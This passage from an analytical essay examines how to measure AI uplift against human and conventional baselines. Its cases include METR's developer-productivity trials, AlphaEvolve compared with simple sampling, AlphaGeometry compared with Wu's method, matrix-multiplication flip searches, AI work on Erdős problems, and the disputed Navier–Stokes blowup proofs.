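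Both the model and the scaffold had changed, so the rerun doesn't show which change mattered more. It also doesn't show that people make an AI perform worse, because nobody ran a new trial in which half the participants had the newer agent. But an official who read only the first study would have badly underestimated what a novice could do a few months later.

### "An elite human researcher"

Mozilla credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 bugs in Firefox 150, but said it had not seen "any bugs that couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher", according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*. The AI may still have added something, because uplift depends on what people would have found without it, and Mozilla's comparison sets no limit on time, money or the number of researchers.

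Suppose an elite researcher finds one such bug a week. Finding all 271 would take more than five years, and many of the bugs would stay in the browser for most of that time. Based on Mozilla's statement, the uplift is zero if the goal is to find a kind of bug that no person can find. But if the goal is to fix as many bugs as possible this spring, the uplift is 271 minus the number Mozilla would have found in that time with the researchers it could actually have hired.

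The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* argues that no human team could have found so many so fast. The claim is plausible but untested, and it depends on the size of the team. If each found one bug a week, 68 elite researchers would finish in four weeks, assuming Mozilla could recruit that many. Mozilla also judged the bugs after seeing the reports, and a flaw often looks easy to find once someone has pointed it out.

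### Why developers' own estimates aren't enough

Asking people how much time AI saved them is cheaper than running a control arm, but a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that even experienced developers can badly misjudge this. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, of about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task.

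On tasks where AI was allowed, the developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On tasks where AI wasn't allowed, they could use their normal tools, including search engines, but no generative AI. Their work without AI is a strong baseline because they knew their own code extremely well.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but their tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20%. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a range of 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the saving they believed in. The result applies to early-2025 tools, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, so more practice might have helped.

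### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, tasks seemed to take 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (range 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). But METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

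Some people refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, eight of them take nine hours each and the other two take two hours each. AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 76, a saving of 24%. If the developer keeps the two tasks on which AI helps most out of the trial, the measured time falls from 80 hours to 72, a saving of only 10%. Assigning the remaining tasks at random can't correct this, because the two excluded tasks are never measured.

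The same bias can arise after tasks are randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest tasks, working without AI would look faster than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

METR is considering several new designs, each with a drawback:

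| Design | What it would improve | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intense trials, possibly with higher pay | More people may accept working without AI | Costs more per hour, and misses long projects |
| The same set tasks for everyone | Nobody can hold back tasks | Developers lose the advantage of knowing their own code |
| Each developer uses AI for everything or nothing | Less reason to choose tasks by whether AI helps | More people may refuse to join, and the result is less precise |

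Higher pay seems the most promising option because it deals with the refusal directly and keeps developers on their own projects. METR also plans to study records of how developers use AI, but those records can't show how long the same work would have taken without it.

### A baseline that moves

Even if everyone agreed to take part, the baseline would keep changing, because skilled people who rely on AI can get out of practice at working without it. Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes without AI and 50 with it. After a year of relying on AI, the developer needs 65 minutes without it but still 50 with it. The measured saving has grown from 10 minutes to 15, although the AI hasn't improved. One of METR's developers compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

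Web search and a reverse engineer's copy of IDA Pro may now have language models built in. A trial that removes these models compares AI with a way of working that few skilled people still use, while one that keeps them measures only what the newest AI adds to slightly older AI. Either result can be useful if the report gives the date and lists the tools each group had.

Reusing old tasks makes it easier to track the change. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists standard task libraries and versioned test set-ups among the remedies researchers are developing. The second hacking study was cheap because its human results already existed. Reuse works only while the tasks' solutions stay out of the models' training data, and it still compares new AI with people as they worked at the time of the first study.

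### Matching the experimental budget

AI research allows a more closely controlled comparison with skilled people, because both sides can use the same amount of computing for experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets eight open-ended tasks, such as choosing the best training data for a small language model. The person or model being tested decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. A researcher who codes slowly is therefore at little disadvantage, and the human experts have a very good tool.

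Everyone got 40 hours of use on one H100, a powerful AI chip, within a limit of 120 working hours. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main measure is

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{chip hours the expert needs to reach a score}}{\text{chip hours the model needs to reach the same score}}$$

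If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a range of 1.15 to 4.37. Part of that uncertainty comes from comparing Opus 5.5 with the experts indirectly, through the older Opus 5.0.

Opus 5.5's advantage in final results was much smaller. Its improvement over a deliberately simple solution was 1.14 times the best expert's, so most of its lead was in using fewer chip hours. A laboratory short of chips would care about the 2.3 figure, while one that simply wants the best result after 40 hours would care about the 1.14.

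Several other things were not matched:

| | Experts | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per attempt | $9,123 | $282 (Opus 5.5) |
| Preparation | 4–16 paid hours of reading | None beforehand |
| AI advice on experiments | Not allowed | Not applicable |
| Result used | Best attempt on each task | Average over six runs |

The first, second and last rows favour the experts. For the price of one expert's attempt, a laboratory could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and keep the best result. The ban on AI advice favours the models, because a researcher today would probably ask one for ideas.

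Only chip hours counted towards the shared budget, so thinking time wasn't matched either. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 when set to think briefly and 1.29 when set to think as long as it could. The ranges overlap, but whether the model falls behind the experts or passes them may depend on how long it is set to think.

The experts were also less used to the set-up. A monitor rejected an average of 5.6 of their experiments per attempt, against 0.5 for Opus 5.5, usually because the instructions were too vague for the coding agent. The rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten chip hours, so the experts were still learning how to work with the agent during the test. Rejected experiments used no chip time, which limits the harm, but a practice task beforehand would have been fairer. Opus 5.5 may also have had an easier time writing instructions because the coding agent was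 another Claude model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 1.6 with the same agent, but its range of 0.77 to 3.02 is consistent with no advantage.

Recruiting another 24 experts and letting them consult Opus 5.5 would show whether a person still adds anything. At the same average cost, the total would be about $219,000, compared with about $13,500 for six runs of Opus 5.5 on every task. That difference helps explain why far more studies test AI alone than test skilled people working with the latest models.

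## In mathematics, would simpler or older methods have found the same result?

Hiring skilled people as a baseline can cost thousands of dollars per attempt, but for some mathematical records, anyone can rerun the search for about $20 and check the answer with a short program.

Many of these records are bounds. One example is the problem of packing 26 circles, of any sizes, into a square with sides of length 1 so that their radii add up to as much as possible. Nobody has proved what the maximum is, but it must be at least as large as the total for any valid packing. A packing is a list of 78 numbers (two coordinates and a radius for each circle), and a program can quickly check that no circles overlap or cross the edge. In 2025 Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve raised the best known total from 2.634 to 2.63586.

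It is easy to confirm that AI set this record, but checking the packing can't show whether AI was necessary. To find out, someone has to try to reach 2.63586 by other means.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve uses a language model to write programs that find the 78 numbers, rather than to produce the numbers directly. As *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes, the system keeps a population of programs, a language model rewrites some of them, and a checker runs and scores the new versions. The best ones go back to the model for further changes. The first program can be very simple. For problems about multiplying matrices, *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the example of a standard optimiser that adjusts numbers step by step to reduce an error.

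People still write the prompt, the starting program and the checker. The checker defines what counts as an answer, so it limits the search much as a fuzz target limits a fuzzer.

### Nine problems at $20 each

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested whether the evolutionary part is worth having by trying two simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, both using Gemini 2.5 Pro. Random sampling gives the model the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best result at the end. Sequential sampling asks for 20 programs, adds three randomly chosen programs that ran successfully to the prompt for the next 20, and starts afresh after ten rounds. Neither method favours high-scoring programs during the search.

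AlphaEvolve isn't public, so the main comparison was with ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system from Sakana AI. Each method got $20 of model use per problem and a prompt with little mathematical guidance. The table also gives the best results from before AlphaEvolve. An arrow shows whether higher or lower is better.

| Problem | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
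|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | 1.5098 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality ↓ | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap ↓ | 0.38093 | 0.38092 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets ↑ | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
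| Ratio of largest to smallest distance ↓ | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles ↑ | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions ↑ | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles ↑ | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and random sampling did so on four. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four, although the differences there are tiny.

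The simple methods did much worse on the kissing number, which is the largest number of equal spheres that can all touch one central sphere of the same size. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, one more than the earlier record, while both simple methods reached only 438. Other problems also showed large gaps. On five of the nine problems, sequential sampling fell short of the record that people had set before AlphaEvolve existed. On the other four, it passed the old record and also caught up with AlphaEvolve.

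DeepMind has not published AlphaEvolve's budget, so *EvoX* (2026), which presents a rival system, leaves out a cost comparison. The budget was probably much more than $20 per problem, so the four ties are good evidence that those records didn't require AlphaEvolve's elaborate search. The five losses are much harder to interpret, because with a hundred times the money, sequential sampling might have caught up or might still have been stuck at 438 spheres. A longer run would help to settle this, and it wouldn't require access to AlphaEvolve.

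The comparison with ShinkaEvolve is fairer but still rough, since ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem. Gideoni and colleagues tuned it slightly because it wasn't competitive on its default settings, and one of its developers helped with the runs. That tuning may have mattered a lot. *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, an earlier version of the study by Gideoni, Tang and colleagues, reported that random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the nine problems, compared with four in the later version.

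A small hint in the prompt also improved the results. For the circle problem, Gideoni and colleagues added a function that calculates the largest possible radii once a program has chosen the circles' centres. This raised the sum of the radii found by random sampling from 2.632 to 2.63598, the same as ShinkaEvolve's. Anyone who gave the function only to the evolutionary system would have mistakenly credited evolution with the gain.

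The design of the search still matters, because a better search can save money and sometimes finds a better answer. *TurboEvolve* (2026) compares two evolutionary systems that used the same model and checker on the 26 circles. OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, spent $22.51 and reached 2.63129, while TurboEvolve spent $1.12 and reached 2.63585. In *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling* (2026), another search method matched or beat two open-source baselines on all nine problems tried, with 5,000 samples each.

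But part of what these searches do is ordinary tuning. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four such systems. They took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and adjusted only the constants, using a standard tuning method and 24 tries per program. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best score from the full run. The AI still deserves credit for the structure of the programs, since it wrote them. But a conventional tool could often have supplied what the later rounds added, with little computation.

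### Who chose the search space?

On the uncertainty inequality, every method in the table reached 0.3521. The problem concerns a function $f$ and its Fourier transform $\hat{f}$, which describes the same function as a mixture of waves. Let $A(f)$ be the distance from zero beyond which $f$ is never negative. For functions that meet certain conditions, $A(f)$ and $A(\hat{f})$ can't both be very small:

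$$A(f)\,A(\hat{f}) \ge C$$

The goal is to find the largest $C$ for which this always holds. Any example function gives an upper limit on $C$, so a smaller product is a better result.

In 2017, mathematicians built their examples by adding together four standard functions with adjustable weights. One condition links the weights, so only three can be chosen freely. The mathematicians reached 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, using the same formulation, reached 0.3521. Almost any competent search can probably find the best combination of three numbers, so the four-way tie is weak evidence of which search is better.

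Gideoni and colleagues then changed the formulation by allowing eight standard functions instead of four and rescaling them to keep the calculations accurate. With the same $20 budget, random sampling, sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve all reached a bound of 0.3482. The new formulation therefore improved the bound by 0.0039, about twenty times AlphaEvolve's improvement under the old one.

This is only one problem, and it had unusual room for improvement because it had only three free numbers. Still, it shows how easily a search can get credit for an expert's choice. The systems could not have made the change because it altered the checker, and they could edit only the programs the checker scored. A current model might well suggest more functions if someone asked it to improve the formulation. The AI would then deserve the credit, but establishing that would require a record of who proposed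 the change, not just the final bound.

### Giving the equations to an ordinary solver

Once someone has written a problem as equations, conventional software can sometimes solve it. In *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) gave several packing problems to two general-purpose solvers, SCIP and FICO Xpress. For circles in a square, they wrote little more than the textbook conditions: every circle lies inside the square, and the distance between any two centres is at least the sum of the two radii. A typical run used one processor thread for about four hours.

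For 32 circles, this gave a total of 2.93957, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.93794. For packing 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon, it gave a side length of 3.9249, compared with AlphaEvolve's 3.9301. The hexagon problem took more mathematical skill to formulate than the circle problem. Two of the five researchers work for FICO, which sells Xpress, but they published the packings, so anyone can check them.

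AI was not necessary for AlphaEvolve's 32-circle record, since software with no language model found a better packing. But AI may have prompted that search, because Berthold and colleagues took up these problems after AlphaEvolve's results had drawn attention to them. Without those results, the record before AlphaEvolve's might have lasted for years.

AI-written search has since regained a narrow lead in hexagon packing. Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026), in *ImprovEvolve*, had a model write one routine that improves a packing and another that disturbs it. They alternated the two, as in a conventional method called basin-hopping, and reached 3.9245 for 11 hexagons.

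AI's lead is more substantial on the second autocorrelation inequality, where a later AlphaEvolve run reached 0.96102 and the best human result was 0.94136. AlphaEvolve's answer is an irregular function with 50,000 steps, a far larger object than a packing of 11 hexagons. Kravatskiy and colleagues raised the bound to 0.96258, but only after a person edited the AI's program to start from AlphaEvolve's answer. They list no result from an ordinary solver for this problem.

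### AlphaGeometry and Wu's method

DeepMind's earlier system AlphaGeometry shows how much a comparison can change when other people rerun the baseline. Published in January 2024, it proved geometry theorems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. A deduction engine applied fixed rules to derive new facts about a diagram. When it got stuck, a language model suggested an extra point to draw, and the engine tried again. DeepMind reported that AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems and that the baseline, Wu's method, solved 10.

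Wu's method, which dates from the 1970s, turns a geometry diagram into polynomial equations and checks by algebra whether the conclusion follows from them. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) reran it on a laptop with existing geometry software and solved 15 of the 30 problems, 14 of them within five seconds each. They couldn't translate four of the problems into the software's format, so the method failed on only 11 of the 26 they tested.

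They also counted the problems that at least one of two methods solved:

| Method | Solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Wu's method, as DeepMind reported it | 10 |
| Wu's method, rerun | 15 |
| Deduction engine or Wu's method | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry or Wu's method | 27 |

After the rerun, AlphaGeometry's lead over Wu's method falls from 15 problems to 10. Its lead over the two conventional methods combined is only 4, but that comparison doesn't let AlphaGeometry use Wu's method too. When AlphaGeometry is also combined with Wu's method, it solves 27 problems to the conventional methods' 21, so the language model still adds 6.

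DeepMind had also tested a stronger baseline than Wu's method. This was its deduction engine with hand-written rules for adding points, which solved 18 problems. The engine itself was partly new, because DeepMind had added reasoning about angles, ratios and distances to an older system of deduction rules. The total of 21 therefore shows what was possible without a language model in 2024, not what people could have done with earlier tools.

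In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) wrote a deduction engine about 20 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's and added points at random, without a neural network. This method solved 25 of the 30 problems. Choosing points with useful properties, such as places where three lines meet, raised the total to 28. They also found a mistake in one of AlphaGeometry's proofs, which lowered AlphaGeometry's score to 24.

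Thirty problems is a small test, so Duan and colleagues collected 409 more. With roughly equal numbers of attempts, AlphaGeometry solved 177, adding random points solved 204, and adding well-chosen points solved 263. The random points were used with a newer engine, which was faster and could make some deductions that AlphaGeometry's couldn't, so the comparison doesn't show that AlphaGeometry's language model was worse than chance. Running the language model with the new engine would separate the effect of the points from that of the engine. The result does show that a neural network is unnecessary for reaching AlphaGeometry's 2024 score.

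AI systems have also improved. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that the second version solved 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54% for the first. Later in 2025, general-purpose models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the IMO by writing proofs in ordinary language, as *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) recounts. The argument over Wu's method no longer concerns current systems, because its result applies only to the first AlphaGeometry and those 30 problems.

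### Multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications

Conventional search has also matched or beaten AI records in matrix multiplication. The standard way to multiply two 5×5 grids of numbers takes 125 multiplications, but some schemes combine the entries first and use fewer. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which learned by trial and error, reduced the best known count from 98 to 96. Both counts are for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, which makes searching easier, but researchers can usually convert the schemes to ordinary numbers.

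Kauers and Moosbauer replied within months with a method that uses no neural network, in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (2022). A scheme is a sum of terms, and each term $a \otimes b \otimes c$ stands for one multiplication. Here $a$ and $b$ say which entries of the two matrices to combine before multiplying, and $c$ says where the product goes in the answer. When two terms share the same $a$, a "flip" rewrites them:

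$$a \otimes b \otimes c + a \otimes b' \otimes c' = a \otimes (b + b') \otimes c + a \otimes b' \otimes (c' - c)$$

Both sides have two terms, so a single flip doesn't reduce the number of terms. But after many random flips, some terms may combine or cancel, which removes a multiplication.

| Date | Method | Starting point | Multiplications for 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AlphaTensor | Learned search | 96 |
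| December 2022 | Flips | Standard method | 97 |
| December 2022 | Flips | AlphaTensor's scheme | 95 |
| December 2023 | Improved flips | Standard method for small matrices | 94 |

In 2022, the result of a conventional search depended on its starting point. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Wood, 2025) reports that flips from the standard method got no lower than 97 multiplications, but flips from AlphaTensor's scheme easily reached 95. Someone who saw only the 95 might have concluded that conventional search had made AlphaTensor unnecessary, when that search had started from AlphaTensor's scheme.

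That conclusion became correct a year later, when *Adaptive Flip Graph Algorithm for Matrix Multiplication* (Arai, Ichikawa and Hukushima, 2023) reached 94 without an AI-generated scheme. Its search occasionally added a multiplication to escape from a dead end, and it started with 2×2 matrices and gradually enlarged them. AlphaTensor therefore seems to have been about a year ahead of conventional search on this problem. Even that could underestimate its effect, because Kauers and Moosbauer published their first flip results as a quick response to AlphaTensor and might have taken longer without it.

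The records for 5×5, 6×6 and 7×7 matrices in this arithmetic now come from flips. In September 2026, Medley, Gokul and colleagues reduced the lowest known number of multiplications for 7×7 matrices from 248 to 245 in *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over $\mathbb{F}_2$*. Their program makes over a billion search steps per second on one graphics chip.

AlphaEvolve's schemes are a harder test for flips. In 2025 it improved the multiplication counts for about a dozen matrix sizes, and four of its 13 new schemes used halves, in some cases with imaginary numbers as well. The usual flip search works in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, which has no equivalent of a half, so it can't find those four schemes however long it runs. Kauers and Wood tried flips in two other kinds of arithmetic that do allow halves, and matched some existing records but beat none. They had more success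 using AlphaEvolve's other nine schemes as starting points for flips, which led to records for several further sizes.

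## How should open mathematical problems solved with AI be counted?

Anyone can rerun an older search for circle packings, but few theorems have an older program to compare against. When an AI proves something new, its developer usually says that the problem was open, meaning that nobody knew of a published solution. That claim relies on the historical record, which is as weak a baseline here as it is for software flaws. A problem may be open because it is very hard, but it may also be open because few people tried it or because its solution is in a paper that nobody connected with the problem.

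The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) left problems of all these kinds. He published more than 1,500 papers and posed hundreds of questions, scattered across many sources. In 2023 Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website. By September 2026 it had 1,217 problems, of which 652 were unsolved, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains that "open" on this site roughly means only that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one.

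### Ten solutions that were already in print

In October 2025 the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used GPT-5 to search for overlooked solutions to Erdős problems. It found papers that solved ten problems listed as open on the Erdős Problems website. Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found existing solutions, not new proofs. Weil deleted the post.

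The uplift was zero if the goal is new theorems, but up to ten problems if the goal is to find out which ones people have already solved, because Bloom had not known of these papers. The exact number depends on what a longer search without AI would have found. Bloom was looking after more than a thousand problems and probably couldn't spend long on each.

Finding an old solution can save someone from spending months on a solved problem, but it can be difficult. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers one Erdős problem, though the paper's authors seem not to have noticed. A search for the problem by name could easily miss a remark like that. Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column since October, mostly through literature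 searches. The right baseline for the problems solved by literature search is a specialist with a search engine and the same amount of time, and nobody seems to have run that comparison.

### DeepMind's 700 problems

Feng and colleagues, most of whom worked at or with Google DeepMind, published an unusually complete account of their failures. In December 2025 they gave an AI agent called Aletheia all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia used the model Gemini Deep Think and checked its own answers before people saw them.

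| Stage | Number left | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 | |
| Answers that passed the AI's own check | 212 | 488 problems produced no such answer |
| Answers with a clear verdict from people | 200 | 12 were too ambiguous to mark |
| Technically correct | 63 | 137 had fundamental errors |
| Correct and meaningful | 13 | 50 answered a question Erdős did not mean |
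| Apparently new | 4 | 9 already had published solutions |

The 50 correct but meaningless answers came from flawed problem statements and misread definitions. Checking the proofs by computer would not have prevented this, because the computer only checks a proof against the statement it receives. In five of the nine cases with earlier solutions, Aletheia pointed to the published solution. In the other four, it produced its own proof, and people later found an older one. Feng and colleagues found no sign in the logs that Aletheia had copied the older proofs, but it might have learned the ideas in training, which they call "subconscious plagiarism".

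*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that 13 out of 700 isn't a success rate for proofs, because it counts old papers along with new proofs. Even 4 out of 700 is hard to interpret. Some of the 700 problems already had solutions or made no sense as written, and the AI's check may have thrown out correct answers that no person ever read.

The hardest step for people was finding out whether a solution was new. The count of new solutions fell from a high of nine as the team and outside experts found older papers that already contained some of them. If the team had announced its results a few weeks earlier, it would have claimed about twice as many new solutions as it finally did.

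Feng and colleagues judged that none of the four remaining solutions would make a research paper on its own, and that some were at the level of student exercises. They think the right expert could easily have solved all of them, except perhaps one. AI therefore solved at most one more problem than a willing expert could have, but four more than experts actually had, because no expert had spent the time. This is a real benefit and shows that AI can help with neglected problems, but it doesn't show that AI can solve hard ones.

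### Choosing the problems first

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, started a public list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It is a good record of what people have reported, but nobody has to report a failed attempt. In a 2026 lecture, Tao said of AI mathematics in general, "Successes are announced and failures are not." The same problem affects security reports.

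A simple total is also a poor measure of ability, because it counts a student exercise the same as a famous conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, write that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques, but that at least three were famous and had been the subject of numerous papers. One was the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that an AI had disproved it.

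Adamczewski and Bloom dealt with both difficulties by fixing a list in advance. From the 652 open problems, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that seemed especially hard and interesting. Each solution had to be one that would be good enough for a leading journal if a person had produced it. An AI had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

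GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems. Two older OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable solved none. All five models used the same scaffold, so the comparison with older and rival models is fair, although it rests on only two successes. Adamczewski and Bloom also reran Astra with different budgets and set-ups. Including the main run, it solved one of the two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, so luck doesn't explain its score. The older models had only one attempt at each problem.

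The main run solved two conjectures for about $20,000, or $10,000 each. Further attempts solved three more, including a question Erdős first asked in 1931, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000. The cheapest successful run cost $47, so someone who reported only that run could truthfully say that an open Erdős problem had cost $47 to solve.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had solutions by 29 October 2026. This count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but a single release from OpenAI that month accounted for many of them. The historical record is a strong baseline here because mathematicians had worked on most of these conjectures for decades. If they had solved 17 every three months, they would have finished the list in a year. Bloom chose the list in August, so nobody could have picked the problems after seeing which ones AI could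 solve.

OpenAI's much larger release contained 722 papers in 372 groups, and the company said it had tried about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the groups were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs by 10 October and repaired 14 others.

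Publishing the number of problems tried was a clear improvement. OpenAI said each of the ten results it announced in August had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026), a software developer, noted that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. For the October results, Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost the same, 4,000 attempts would cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution.

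### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that the equations give it infinite speed after a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours, and the proof is correct.

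No earlier automatic prover was a serious competitor, so we would learn nothing from rerunning one. The problem was among the best known in mathematics, so a lack of attention can't explain this result either. The useful baseline is what mathematicians with ordinary AI tools would have proved, and when. Unusually, two people were already working on nearly the same problem with AI help.

They were Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. Buckmaster says that on 15 August they proved blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations, a simpler version of Navier–Stokes without viscosity. They built on a strategy from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa that, according to Buckmaster, almost nobody else was using. OpenAI began its search on 1 September after hearing a rumour that it later connected with the pair. Buckmaster had been putting drafts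 into OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. He asked whether the company's model had trained on the drafts or had access to them, and says he got no answer about training. He has called for an independent investigation but says he isn't accusing anyone.

OpenAI denies that its employees or agents saw the pair's work before it became public. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads its mathematics research, says the company did not use the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models, but OpenAI says it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, says the two approaches appear different, which Buckmaster disputes. OpenAI credits the pair with solving the Euler problem independently and says it offered to publish jointly. The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI pressed Buckmaster to leave Alpöge off a paper.

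The dispute affects the uplift but not the correctness of the proof. Even on OpenAI's account, the rumour was a hint that a problem of this kind was within reach and worth a very large search. If the drafts also improved the model, some of the pair's work contributed to OpenAI's result, and comparing the two would count that work on both sides.

The search was also far beyond an ordinary budget. Willison calculates that the agents' output on all the problems they tried, about 300 billion tokens, would cost $15 million at public prices for GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes accounted for about 130 billion of those tokens, or roughly $6.5 million.

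Stronger results came on 20 November. Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had proved blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force, and that Alpöge and Buckmaster had done the same for Navier–Stokes. Both proofs are correct, and both relied heavily on AI. The Navier–Stokes proof is stronger than OpenAI's because a force of zero is still a smooth force.

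It came 76 days after OpenAI's agents finished, which suggests their search brought the forced result forward by weeks or months, not years. The pair might have needed less time for the forced result alone, since they went on to prove something harder. Quomodocumque's *Finite-time blowup*, a blog post from the night the pair announced the Euler result, says Tao already thought their method was in principle not far from Navier–Stokes. But access to OpenAI's proof may have saved them time. Alpöge may also have had better models than most mathematicians can use, in which case ordinary tools could do less than the pair's progress suggests.

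None of this shows how long people would have taken without AI, or what AI would have done without the earlier human work. According to Quanta Magazine, both teams relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strategy. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called those two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

The uplift also depends on what the proof is for. On 3 September, before either team had published, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. The answer has little direct practical use, because engineers already know from experience what their fluid models can and can't do. Getting it a few months earlier is a gain if the goal is to settle the question, but it could be a loss if the goal is to develop ideas that help with other problems, especially if mathematicians stop sharing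 promising work for fear that a company will finish it first.

### Unpublished questions and random samples

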